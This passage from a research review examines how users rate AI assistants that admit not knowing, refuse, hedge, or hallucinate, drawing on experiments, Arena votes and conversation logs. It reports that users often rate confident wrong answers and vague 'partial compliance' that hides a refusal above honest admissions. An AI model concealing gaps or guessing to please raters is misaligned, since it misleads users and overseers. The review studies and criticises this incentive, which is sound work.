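| Two bare admissions | 3.13 | 3.30 |
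| Two explained admissions | 3.21 | 3.32 |
| Four bare admissions | 2.91 | 3.21 |
| Four explained admissions | 2.98 | 3.22 |

Four plain admissions lowered average satisfaction by almost half a point, but the rating of the whole assistant was only 0.14 lower. The ratings of the whole assistant are estimates for a participant with an average need for cognitive closure.

Part of the explanation is that one measure rates a single answer and the other rates the assistant as a whole. Someone who wanted to know about spicy food and ulcers got nothing from "I'm unable to answer that question" and could fairly give it a 1, but still find the assistant friendly and intelligent because of its other replies. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment by Papenmeier et al. (2023) on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. People considered a classifier that withheld its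 prediction in uncertain cases as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction.

The system-level rating is also less precise. Participants' scores varied more on it than their average satisfaction did, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The assistant that always answered scored 0.09 higher on average than the other four, and a drop of 0.16, like the one in average satisfaction, is well within the 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.28. The result rules out a large loss of goodwill from a few admissions, at least over a session of about 17 minutes, but a small loss is still possible. Regular users who meet admissions every day for months might become less tolerant or learn to work around them.

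### Who minds most

Before the questions began, Nahar and colleagues measured each participant's need for cognitive closure, or desire for a definite answer, with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They then compared people one standard deviation above the average with people one standard deviation below it.

Contrary to the most obvious prediction, people with a high need for closure did not penalise individual admissions more than others did. The gap in satisfaction between answers and admissions was 1.93 points for them and 1.96 for people with a low need. Since nearly everyone gave the bare admissions the lowest score, the scale may have left no room for a difference to appear.

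Ratings of the assistant as a whole did differ with participants' need for closure. Participants with a high need gave 3.64 to the assistant that always answered and an average of 3.23 to the four that sometimes admitted not knowing something. Those with a low need gave 3.06 and 3.30, a difference in the opposite direction that was not significant. These opposite tendencies help explain why the overall ratings looked so stable.

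People who want definite answers seem to have been especially pleased with the assistant that always gave one. Its rating rose by more than half a point with the need for closure, while ratings of the assistants that admitted gaps barely changed, falling from 3.30 to 3.23. The researchers instead describe the high-need group as evaluating systems with admissions more negatively, which is true in comparison with the assistant that always answered but seems less accurate.

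People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at noticing when the assistant was wrong. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, compared with a gap of 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. An assistant that guessed more often to please people with a high need for closure would give more false answers to those less likely to notice the errors. The difference is modest, however, and the researchers measured need for closure rather than manipulating it, so something correlated with it could be responsible.

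Explanations may be a better way to accommodate these users. Among people with a high need for closure, satisfaction averaged over all types of reply was 0.28 points higher with explained admissions than with bare ones, compared with 0.05 points higher among those with a low need. An explanation at least resolves the uncertainty about why there is no answer. But for satisfaction with the admissions alone, the need for closure did not significantly change the effect of an explanation, so this is more a lead for further research than an established result.

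### Whether admissions make other answers more credible

Someone who hears an adviser say "I don't know" might reasonably trust the adviser's other statements more, because the adviser seems to speak only when sure. Two studies cited by Nahar and colleagues give some support to this idea. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people do not necessarily react badly when advisers express uncertainty. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that advisers sometimes appear more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to another.

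Admitting gaps did not significantly change how accurate participants found the assistant's answers. They rated the accuracy of its correct answers at 3.98 when it always answered and between 3.86 and 3.92 when it sometimes admitted a gap. Their ratings for hallucinations also barely changed. Participants did not find the assistant's other answers significantly more confident after admissions.

Participants were right not to give extra credit, because half of the assistant's answers were false in every group. To make room for the admissions, the researchers removed equal numbers of correct answers and hallucinations, so an assistant that admitted not knowing four answers was no more reliable on the other 14 questions than one that answered everything. Participants never learned which answers were correct, but they had some ability to tell, and what they noticed gave them no reason to think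 the assistant was careful about when to answer.

A fairer test would have the assistant admit that it doesn't know only where it would otherwise hallucinate. With four such admissions, it would give nine correct answers and five false ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 50% to 64%. Participants could notice the higher accuracy, particularly if they learned the correct answers as they went along.

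Even such well-chosen admissions could lower average satisfaction, because participants rated hallucinations above admissions. If each type of reply kept its rating from the experiment, replacing two hallucinations with explained admissions would lower the average from 3.38 to 3.26, and replacing four with bare admissions would lower it to 2.99. Greater trust could offset the loss if it raised satisfaction with each remaining answer by 0.13 points in the first case, or by about half a point in the second.

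## Experiments on adding partial or related information

The "I don't know" replies that Nahar and colleagues tested contained no information about the topic, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate such a reply if something useful followed it. Other researchers have tested adding tentative answers, lists, further questions and an offer of human help, and participants usually preferred replies that included something they could use. However, most of this work predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and much of it concerns misunderstandings or policy refusals. None of these experiments compared the same information with and without a statement of what was missing, so they don't show whether including that statement makes users like a reply less.

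### Inferring an answer from a little information

*I Don't Know Exactly but I Know a Little* (Lee and Lee, 2021) comes closest to the ferry question. This short paper, published in the Extended Abstracts of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is about conversational agents that disappoint people by giving the same reply, such as "I don't know", when they lack the information for a proper answer.

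Lee and Lee tested four response strategies that used different degrees of inference and information. In the ferry example, "probably yes" would be an inference and the €4 fare would be information, and an assistant could give either or both. Usability and user experience differed between the strategies, but the abstract does not name the best one, give a sample size or scores, or mention professional tasks. The paper is therefore evidence that users care what an agent says when it lacks an answer but, despite its title, not that they like an agent that "knows a little".

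### Questions, lists and human help

An agent can ask the user for more detail or offer several possibilities instead of inferring an answer. Qianli Ma and colleagues (2022), in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*, ran two studies of situations where the information a user needs is uncertain. In the first, participants rated an agent that asked a further question higher than one that replied directly. In the second, participants rated a ranked list highest, then an unranked list, then a direct reply.

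The two studies were separate, so they don't show whether people prefer a question or a list. In the first study, men had no significant preference for the further question, which limits how general that result is.

Whether a list would help with a knowledge gap depends on what the assistant is unsure of. If bicycle rules differ by route, and the assistant knows all the rules but not the cyclist's route, a list of the routes and their rules contains the answer. If it knows none of the Sunday rules, it could still rank the routes by how likely they are to allow bicycles. Users might well like that list, but it would be a set of guesses.

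A list also won in Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, an experiment on what a chatbot should do after misunderstanding a request. The 203 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read scripted chats about banking, shopping or travel. In the banking chat, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card. It then uses one of eight strategies:

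| Strategy | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Top response | Acts on its best guess without mentioning any doubt |
| Repeat | Says that it did not understand and repeats its opening prompt |
| Confirmation | Asks whether its best guess is right |
| Options | Lists the likeliest requests, plus "none of the above" |
| Defer | Transfers the customer to a human agent |
| Keyword highlight | Marks the words in the customer's message that led to its guess |
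| Keyword confirmation | Names those words and asks whether it has understood |
| Out-of-vocabulary | Marks the words that it did not recognise |

Each participant compared ten pairs of chats and picked the better one in each pair. Two of the ten pairs were attention checks. The researchers used the remaining 1,624 choices to rank the strategies with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each strategy a strength. Under this model, the chance that someone prefers a strategy of strength a to one of strength b is a/(a + b). A strategy three times as strong as another should therefore be preferred in 75% of comparisons between them.

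Offering options beat all seven other strategies by a statistically significant margin. Participants said it resolved the problem faster and saved them typing, though some complained of clutter and extra reading. Marking the unrecognised words came second overall, partly because it helped people rephrase.

Participants ranked the transfer to a human agent last in the half of the chats where the customer's second attempt succeeded. In the other half, where the second attempt also failed, they ranked the transfer second, even though the human agent could not solve the problem immediately either.

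Those failed chats are the better guide to knowledge gaps, because rephrasing can't supply a missing Sunday rule. The company's phone number might be more useful than anything else the assistant could add.

Participants still liked being offered options when the chat failed. One liked that the options ended the conversation sooner instead of "stringing me along". A list of what the assistant can answer may help in a similar way when it admits it doesn't know something, because users can see at once that their question isn't on the list.

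Participants generally disliked the top response, in which the chatbot acted on its guess, and some called it rude. The mistake was visible, since anyone who asks about a daughter and gets a reply about a new card can see that the chatbot has gone wrong. Users may not object to an unflagged guess when they can't see that it is wrong, as when a cyclist reads "Yes, the ferry takes bicycles on Sundays." The dislike of visible mistakes is therefore compatible with Nahar and colleagues' finding that participants rated hallucinations higher than admissions of not knowing.

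People may also care less about these differences when using a chatbot than when comparing two transcripts. For the master's thesis *Investigating User Experience of Chatbot Repair Strategies in Simple Versus Complex Tasks*, Rios (2022) had students carry out a task with what they thought was an internet company's chatbot, but Rios was typing its scripted replies. The script included several deliberate failures to understand, and each student saw only one recovery method: repeating the prompt, asking for confirmation or offering options.

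The method made no detectable difference to the students' ratings of usability, usefulness and satisfaction (p = 0.968). This doesn't overturn the earlier preference for options, because the study was too small. Only 30 students took part, about five for each combination of method and task, and Rios had calculated that detecting even a large effect would take 70.

The students gave somewhat better ratings after a simple task than after a complex one (p = 0.075). Rios counts this as significant by using a looser threshold than the usual 0.05, and the difference appeared only after adjusting for how long the task took. The complex task involved four breakdowns and the simple one only two, so students may have been reacting to the number of failures rather than to complexity.

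The best way to recover could also depend on the request. In *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), a study of customer service chatbots, participants' answers to open-ended questions suggested a connection between the nature of the request and the repair strategy. The same may be true when an assistant doesn't know the answer. Someone planning next month's trip can wait for a human agent, while someone already standing on the quay probably wants the assistant's best guess and an honest estimate of how reliable it is.

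### Saying what is missing

An assistant can change how it says it doesn't know without adding other information. Shrivastava, Dhole and colleagues (2021), in *Saying No is An Art*, argue that a fixed reply such as "I don't know the answer to that question" can make it seem that the system did not understand. They built two programs that word the admission to fit the question.

The first program analyses the grammar of the question, finds a matching template and switches the pronouns. "How can I join MIT?" becomes "I am not sure how you can join MIT." The templates covered only about 55% of a large set of real questions, so the researchers used the program's replies, paired with paraphrases of the original questions, to train a language model that could respond to any question. Its reply to the MIT question was "I am not sure what the eligibility criteria for MIT are."

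The template's reply contains no information about MIT, but it shows that the system understood the question, so the user knows that rephrasing it won't help. The model's reply goes a little further by hinting that there are eligibility criteria to look up. However, it expresses uncertainty about something slightly different from what the user asked. Sometimes the difference is large. For example, when asked whether it was excited about research on natural language processing, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the benefits of natural language processing were.

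Human raters scored the template replies higher for relevance (3.97 out of 5, against 3.66 for the model's replies), but more of the model's replies were grammatical (87% against 82%). The raters did not score satisfaction or compare either kind of reply with a plain "I don't know". The idea that users prefer tailored admissions of not knowing is based on Yu et al. (2016), which Shrivastava and colleagues cite as showing that canned replies reduce engagement. Current models can easily write tailored admissions, so researchers could use them to test whether stock wording is why frequent explanations had so little effect in Nahar and colleagues' experiment.

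An assistant can also give an answer and say what is missing. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, asked 160 crowd workers to rate replies to ten questions, such as how the United States reacted to the Black Lives Matter movement. Some replies were accurate, while others contained errors, left out parts of a complex issue or gave only one side of it.

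Most workers also saw explanations with the replies, giving the source, the system's confidence and, where the reply was flawed, a warning about its limitations. For some workers, the researchers made the explanations "noisy": the source did not support the reply, the confidence score was reversed and the warning was irrelevant. For example, a reply on a controversial topic might come with a warning that the source was out of date, but no mention of the controversy.

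Workers found replies less useful when the explanations were noisy, but the accuracy of the reply itself had no significant effect on its usefulness rating. They noticed when the stated confidence did not match their own, but noise did not significantly change how well they thought the assistant had helped them realise its limitations. Showing the explanations as text or as graphics also made little difference to usefulness.

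The researchers corrupted all three explanations together, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the drop in usefulness. They also left out cases in which the system finds no answer. Łajewska and colleagues think the system should then say so and not attempt a response, which rules out the flagged related information that the ferry assistant could give.

Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with flags. "Fares may have changed since this page was updated" may well be true, but it doesn't tell the cyclist that the Sunday rule is missing. It could even make the fare more misleading, because by Grice's reasoning the cyclist would expect an assistant that mentions a doubt about the price to mention any doubt about Sundays too. If users don't notice when a warning is irrelevant, a flag has to name the missing information to help them.

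### Vague answers to sensitive requests

The strongest result in favour of adding information comes from policy refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* reports an experiment in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies. The requests looked harmless, but participants had to imagine making them for a particular reason. One request was for classic jokes, which participants imagined wanting for a light-hearted coffee-table book in one version and for offending people in another.

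The researchers used GPT-4o to write five kinds of reply. Half of the replies that each participant saw complied fully, and each of the others used a different way of refusing. The five kinds resemble replies to a knowledge gap, though the reason for withholding an answer is different:

| Strategy | What the reply does | Closest reply to a knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly | Bare admission |
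| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason | Explained admission |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers related information | Flagged related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information with no sign of refusing | Unflagged related information |
| Full compliance | Fulfils the request | Complete answer |

Participants preferred full compliance, even when their imagined motive was malicious. Among the refusals, they rated partial compliance best and direct refusal worst, with the other two in between. The researchers report that partial compliance reduced negative perceptions, measured as the shortfall from full compliance, by more than half compared with direct refusal. For example, if a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by two points on the seven-point scale, partial compliance would lower it by less than one.

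The finding on partial compliance doesn't establish that an assistant that doesn't know the answer should also give whatever general information it has, because partial compliance was deliberately vague. The researchers' definition excludes any explicit statement of refusal, and they describe the effect as "an illusion of compliance". When a model refuses for policy reasons, it may be withholding a specific answer to prevent harm, and there is at least an argument for doing so tactfully. An assistant with a knowledge gap has no such answer to withhold. If it writes about ferries and bicycles without mentioning that it doesn't know the Sunday rule, it prevents no harm, and the cyclist may take the reply for a yes.

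Participants also rated how open the model had been about its decision-making. Partial compliance, which hid the refusal, again scored higher than a direct refusal that said "I can't answer that." Participants may have been judging how forthcoming the reply was in general. Whatever the reason, a developer who relied on users' ratings of transparency could end up with an assistant that conceals its gaps.

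Redirection is closer to what an honest assistant would do when it doesn't know something, because it openly declines before offering related information. But its result was much less encouraging, as participants rated it slightly below a refusal with an explanation, particularly for transparency.

The gap between partial compliance and redirection can't be attributed to the flag alone, because the two replies also differed in content. Partial compliance stayed on the subject of the request, while redirection pointed towards a safer one. Someone who wants old jokes may be satisfied with general remarks about them but have no use for advice on where to read about the history of comedy. A fair test of the flag would compare replies that give identical information with and without it.

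The participants were also role-playing and did not need the jokes themselves, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in role. Each participant saw partial compliance only once, so the experiment provides little evidence about users who get repeated vague replies and gradually realise that the assistant never quite answers. How well a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than their imagined motive did. This fits expectation violation theory and suggests that vague replies could lose their appeal once people learn to expect more specific ones.

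The researchers also examined whether models would learn partial compliance in training. A reward model scores replies so that another model can learn to produce the kind that score well. The researchers gave all five kinds of reply to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. These models often scored partial compliance lowest among the refusal strategies, and several ranked direct refusal first when the request came with a malicious motive. In a separate test, nine language models also used partial compliance less often than the other refusals.

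Scores depended heavily on context. When the request looked harmless and the motive was benign, most reward models favoured full and partial compliance, but a malicious motive shifted them towards direct and explained refusals. (The researchers also state that partial compliance was often the least favoured refusal in every condition, which is hard to reconcile with this result.) The reward models also differed. Two of them ranked full compliance first on requests that looked harmful, whatever the motive.

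The paper treats the reward models' low scores for partial compliance as a failure to reflect what users want, which is a reasonable complaint about policy refusals. When the assistant lacks knowledge, a low score would be appropriate for a vague reply that hides the gap, but not for one that states the gap and then says what the assistant does know. The researchers did not test whether the reward models score these two kinds of reply differently.

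### Comparisons still to be made

The experiments cover most of the things an assistant could add, but rarely in the situation that matters here:

| Addition | Source | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference and information | Lee and Lee | Knowledge gap | Ratings differed between strategies |
| Further question | Qianli Ma and colleagues | Uncertain information | Better than a direct reply |
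| List of possibilities | Qianli Ma and colleagues | Uncertain information | Better than a direct reply, especially if ranked |
| List of possibilities | Ashktorab and colleagues | Misunderstanding | Best of eight strategies |
| Referral to a person | Ashktorab and colleagues | Misunderstanding | Second if the next attempt failed, last if it succeeded |
| Warning about limitations | Łajewska and colleagues | Flawed answer | No significant sign that users noticed irrelevant warnings |
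| Flagged related information | *Let Them Down Easy!* | Policy refusal | Better than a direct refusal, slightly worse than an explained one |
| Unflagged general information | *Let Them Down Easy!* | Policy refusal | Best of four refusals |

Newer work has not repeated the older experiments with current models. Nahar and colleagues used recent models but tested only reasons for not answering. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how AI agents behave on everyday tasks and separates flagged from unflagged assumptions. In its categories, an agent that lacks a necessary fact can ask and wait, ask while going ahead, state its assumptions and go ahead, go ahead as if its assumptions were established, or silently leave out the part that depends on the fact. Users did not rate these behaviors.

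One of the categories, asking while going ahead, combines two additions that the older experiments tested separately. An assistant could write, "Bicycles normally travel on the car deck for €4. Which route are you taking?" This would give the user some information immediately and might still lead to a full answer. But it includes no warning that the answer may depend on the route, so a user who doesn't reply could leave with the wrong idea.

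Researchers have studied partial answers even less than related information. Apart from Lee and Lee's strategies, the closest evidence is Pasch's analysis of votes on disclaimers, in which the model notes a limitation but still attempts the task. Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced users' confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Lower reliance is the intended effect when the answer is doubtful, but it doesn't show whether users also like the reply less.

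A single experiment could settle much of this by showing different people these replies to the same ferry question:

1. "I can't find the Sunday rule."
2. "Bicycles travel on the car deck for €4."
3. "I can't find the Sunday rule. Bicycles travel on the car deck for €4."
4. "Probably yes."
5. "I can't find the Sunday rule, but probably yes."
6. "I can't find the Sunday rule. The ferry company runs services to the island."

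The second and third replies differ only in the flag, as do the fourth and fifth. Comparing the first with the third would show whether including the fare makes an admission of not knowing more acceptable. The sixth adds an unnecessary sentence of similar length, to test whether any improvement comes only from the appearance of effort.

Participants would rate their satisfaction and then say whether they thought the ferry took bicycles on Sundays, with "I'm not sure" as an option. If the unflagged fare pleased people more but left more of them falsely confident, the experiment would measure both effects. The researchers would need many such questions whose true answers varied, all about things an assistant could plausibly not know, unlike most of Nahar and colleagues' questions.

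Telling half of the participants the general bicycle policy beforehand would also help. The fare would then be new to some people and a waste of time for others, as it was for the day-tripper and the tour operator. If those who already knew it still preferred the longer reply, satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to decide how much information an assistant should add.

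## Votes and conversation logs from deployed assistants

People who bring their own questions to an assistant also tend to vote against replies that don't answer them. In Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena, the website where users compare replies from two models, ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, replies that mentioned a limitation but still attempted an answer won 30%, and replies that declined because of a technical limitation won 16%. These votes are the best evidence from real use that people prefer a partial answer that mentions a limitation to a reply that only admits one, although the two kinds of reply responded to different questions. Logs of whether users continued a conversation are harder to interpret.

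### How each kind of reply fared

Pasch began with 57,477 comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user had sent only one message. To sort the nearly 100,000 replies, Pasch labelled 3,500 by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that assigns each reply to one of five types. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing. The results were as follows:

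| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical disclaimers are mostly partial answers labeled as partial. Technical refusals include admissions of not knowing, with or without an explanation, and replies that decline and then offer related information. Ethical refusals are refusals on policy grounds.

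Technical refusals had a win rate 20 percentage points lower than normal answers, while technical disclaimers had one only 6 points lower. On these figures, attempting an answer with a disclaimer instead of refusing recovers 14 of the 20 points, or 70%.

That is probably too generous, because the rival model sometimes refused as well, which made a refusal or disclaimer more likely to win. Against normal answers alone, technical refusals won 13% of comparisons and technical disclaimers won 25%. In comparisons between two normal answers, each side wins equally often on average, so if about 31% of those comparisons are ties, a normal answer wins roughly 34%. Disclaimers then recover 12 of the roughly 21 points that refusals lose, a little over half.

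Pasch's regression gives almost the same result. It adjusts for the models that wrote the replies, the type of the rival reply, the length of both replies and how closely they matched the question. After these adjustments, the win rate was 21.4 points lower for technical refusals than for normal answers and 9.8 points lower for technical disclaimers, so attempting an answer recovers 11.6 points. The adjustment for length matters because a disclaimer with an answer is usually longer than a refusal, and longer replies generally won more votes.

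### Why a partial answer might not rescue a refusal

Even the adjusted figures don't show what would happen if a model replaced its refusals with partial answers, because the two kinds of response were given to different questions. In Pasch's examples, a question about Real Madrid's weekend line-up gets a disclaimer and a question about the current gold price gets a refusal. A football fan gets most of what they want from a likely line-up, but someone about to sell a ring has little use for a guess at the gold price, so a model that started guessing at prices might win few extra votes.

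The 16% win rate covers all technical refusals, including those for tasks the model can't perform. People may find these more or less forgivable than missing knowledge, so the win rate for "I don't know" alone could be higher or lower.

Classifier errors probably make refusals look slightly better than they are. Normal answers are so common that mislabelling even a small share of them would add many to the refusal categories and raise those win rates towards 36%.

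Voters didn't have to check any facts either, so a confident invention that beat an honest admission counted as a win.

The votes support the prediction that users forgive an admission more readily than a policy refusal. After adjustment, ethical refusals won 37.5 points less often than normal answers, while technical refusals won 21.4 points less often. But the reason for refusing may not explain the whole difference. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), an analysis of preference data, found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Ethical refusals may face stronger competition, because a rival model may supply exactly what the user asked for, but may be just as unable to look up the gold price.

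### Length and fit to the question

Pasch also examined what distinguished the refusals that did better, analysing 3,202 technical and 2,655 ethical refusals separately and leaving out disclaimers. The two measures were length and textual similarity, a score for how close the reply is in meaning to the user's question. "I can't find a rule about bicycles on the Sunday ferry" scores higher than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which fits any question.

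Technical refusals won 2.5 points more often for each standard deviation increase in their similarity to the question. This modestly supports Shrivastava and colleagues' idea of wording an admission around the question. But adding related information, such as a sentence about bicycle fares, would also raise the similarity score, so the measure can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of added information.

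Length had a clear effect only for ethical refusals, whose win rate rose 9 points for each standard deviation of length. For technical refusals the estimated rise was 2.6 points, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +8 points, so a useful benefit from length is still possible, and we can't tell from the votes whether the effort heuristic applies to admissions.

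### Newer votes

The votes date from 2024 or earlier, and many assistants can now search the web for a gold price. Users may have changed too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how Arena's users judged the same models over many months, argues that users' standards have risen.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 more recent comparisons between 105 models from Arena, as the site is now called. The votes come from summer 2024 and from April to July 2025. One language model scored every reply for accuracy from 0 to 10, and another marked whether the reply's wording was tentative. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to users' choices.

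Tentative wording made users only slightly less likely to prefer a reply. If two replies were otherwise identical and the user chose one of them, the tentative one would win about 47.5% of the time. Accuracy mattered far more. A reply scored 7 for accuracy would beat one scored 3 about 73% of the time, or about 71% if only the more accurate reply was tentative. Users also seem to differ, since the estimated spread in their preferences implies that over a third like tentative wording, though the estimate of that spread is imprecise.

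This is encouraging for flagged partial answers but is weak evidence about admissions of ignorance, which Fradkin and colleagues did not code separately. Their scoring rules give an accuracy score of 0 or 1 both to fabricated replies and to replies that fail to address a factual question. A bare "I don't know" could therefore get the same score as a fabrication, and any dislike of admissions would look like a preference for accuracy.

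*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) examined how Arena votes relate to traits of the replies, including admissions of uncertainty. A language model judged which of two replies showed a given trait more strongly. Each trait was then scored from −1 to 1, based on how closely the votes followed it and how often the two replies differed in it. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, as did refusing to answer. Making more confident statements scored 0.10, about the same as being more factually correct (0.11).

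A score of −0.05 can reflect strong dislike of refusals. If one reply was more of a refusal than the other in only 6% of comparisons, the score could not fall below −0.06 even if every voter chose against the refusal. The figures are also correlations, so confident replies may have won partly because they contained more information.

Newer votes are no better as a test of truth. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web, explicitly does not treat the preferred reply as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

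### Whether users continue after a refusal

A vote records which reply someone preferred, but not whether they kept using the assistant. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect this from existing logs of conversations with 15 models. The difficulty is that people whose requests get refused differ from other users. They may be testing the model, for example, and ready to leave whatever it replies. Kireyev's solution uses the fact that models choose their words partly at random, so that the same model can refuse a request from one person and fulfil it for another. The method works as follows:

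1. Label the model's first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not, and record whether the user then sent another message.
2. Represent the meaning of the user's request as a list of numbers, and add a moderation score for how risky its content is. Keep only requests that score above 0.01.
3. Look for near-identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled. Among these, chance largely decides who gets the refusal.
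4. For each refused user, use similar conversations to estimate the probability of continuing if the model had complied.
5. Compare those estimates with what the refused users did, correct for errors in the estimates, and average the result.

Ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with an identical request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. After one of the refusals, the user left. The estimated probability that this user would have continued after a compliant reply was 29%. Across all 36,410 conversations in that set, Kireyev estimates that a refusal made users 13.4 percentage points less likely to continue.

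The adjustment can greatly change the result. With Koala-13b, an older model, users who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue than others, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only 3 points and not statistically significant. People who made risky requests were less likely to continue in any case. Kireyev points out that Pasch's analysis of votes makes no such causal adjustment.

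The logs gave 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the chance that the user continued the conversation, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six were indistinguishable from zero. The size of the reduction depended on the users as well as the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky requests.

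The method assumes that nothing else about a request affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Matching makes this plausible but can't prove it. The conversations also took place between 2023 and mid-2025, on research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers.

The choice of requests is the more serious limitation for studying knowledge gaps. Kireyev's analysis would exclude a question about bicycles on a ferry, because the question's moderation score is close to zero. Most of the refusals the analysis covers presumably concern policy, and the results can't show how many people leave after "I don't know".

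Kireyev suggests that the same method could measure the effect of other features that vary by chance, such as hedging. An operator could look for factual questions that a model sometimes answered and sometimes replied to with "I don't know". But whether users continued the conversation would be a poor measure of success. Someone who gets an answer may have no reason to write again, so if "I don't know" made users reword their questions, it would appear to increase engagement.

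A similar problem appears after refusals. Kireyev used a language model to classify the messages users sent when they continued a conversation after being refused. It classified 58% as repeating or rephrasing the request and another 20% as trying to trick or pressure the assistant into complying.

### Leaving a banking chatbot

Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied three months of logs from 2017 in which 1,685 people used a Taiwanese bank's chatbot for things like exchange rates and credit cards. The researchers counted users as having abandoned the chatbot if they did not return for more than ten days.

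About 9% of exchanges failed, all because the chatbot didn't understand the request rather than because it lacked the answer. In roughly half of these, it said it wasn't sure what the user meant and asked them to rephrase or leave a message on the website. In the rest, it misread the request and replied to something else.

Li, Yeh and colleagues report that 14.9% of users who met a first failure abandoned the chatbot, as did 25.9% of those who met a second failure in a row. Of all abandonments, 45% followed a single failure, because single failures are much more common than long runs of them.

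Even the 14.9% is hard to judge without knowing how many people didn't return after a successful exchange. Users averaged only 1.7 sessions, so many probably came with one question and had no reason to come back.

The logs also allow a rough comparison between admitting a failure and guessing. For ordinary requests, users reacted similarly whether the chatbot said it didn't understand or misread them. When users were adding an explanation to an earlier message, more than half abandoned the chatbot if it said it didn't understand, and about half as many did if it misread them. When users tried to restart a conversation, twice as many left after a misreading as after the chatbot said it didn't understand. Both of these cases are rare, however. The chatbot said it didn't understand an added explanation only about 40 times in the whole log, so the results are weak grounds for preferring a wrong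 guess.

Users who stayed did not always get what they wanted. After about 40% of failures they moved to another subject, and in a third of those cases they did not return to the original one within ten days. A simple measure of continued conversation would count all of these users as retained.

### When leaving is the sensible choice

The banking customers had other channels, including the bank's website, app and branches. Li, Yeh and colleagues argue that leaving the chatbot is not always bad if a better channel exists and the user isn't leaving out of helplessness. They recommend that a chatbot give people links and contact details for such channels. After a second failure, they recommend that a member of staff take over or that the chatbot offer more guidance.

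The argument is stronger for knowledge gaps, where rephrasing can't help. If the ferry assistant replies, "I can't find the Sunday rule, but the ferry office can tell you on this number," the cyclist's best option is to leave and call. In a log that counts messages, this would look like a lost user. If the assistant instead offered three paragraphs about the island's cycle paths, the cyclist might keep talking and have less time to call before the office closed.

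Operators could distinguish these cases by recording whether users follow the link or tap the number, reword the same question, or return later with a different one. Many people have only one question, so operators would need to compare the return rate with the rate for similar users who got an answer. They could also give the phone number to a random half of the users whose questions the assistant can't answer. If those users left sooner but came back as often as the other half in later weeks, the shorter conversations wouldn't be a concern.

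Tracking whether users return would also help to expose bad guesses. A cyclist who reads "Yes, the ferry takes bicycles on Sundays" will probably say thanks and close the window, so the conversation will look like a success. If the ferry crew then turns the cyclist away, the only sign in the logs may be that the cyclist never uses the assistant again.

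## What users believe and do after the reply

Experiments that ask people for their own answers show whether they believed an assistant's wrong answer, which conversation logs don't. In these experiments, people often adopted the wrong answers and became more confident. When the assistant began some of its answers with "I'm not sure, but...", people relied on it less and got more questions right.

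None of the assistants in these experiments replied "I don't know". The researchers tested wrong advice, hedged answers and confidence labels, so the results bear on admissions only indirectly. They mostly show what users lose when an assistant answers a question it should have left open. (Studies of experts whose software withholds uncertain predictions come closer to a direct test.)

### Wrong advice and people's own "I don't know"

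Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether people still admit their ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline instead of typing an answer, and only some had access to answers from an AI model. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

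In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. The gap widened to 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Paid participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

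| How participants got the advice | Paid for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any pay | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of any pay | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
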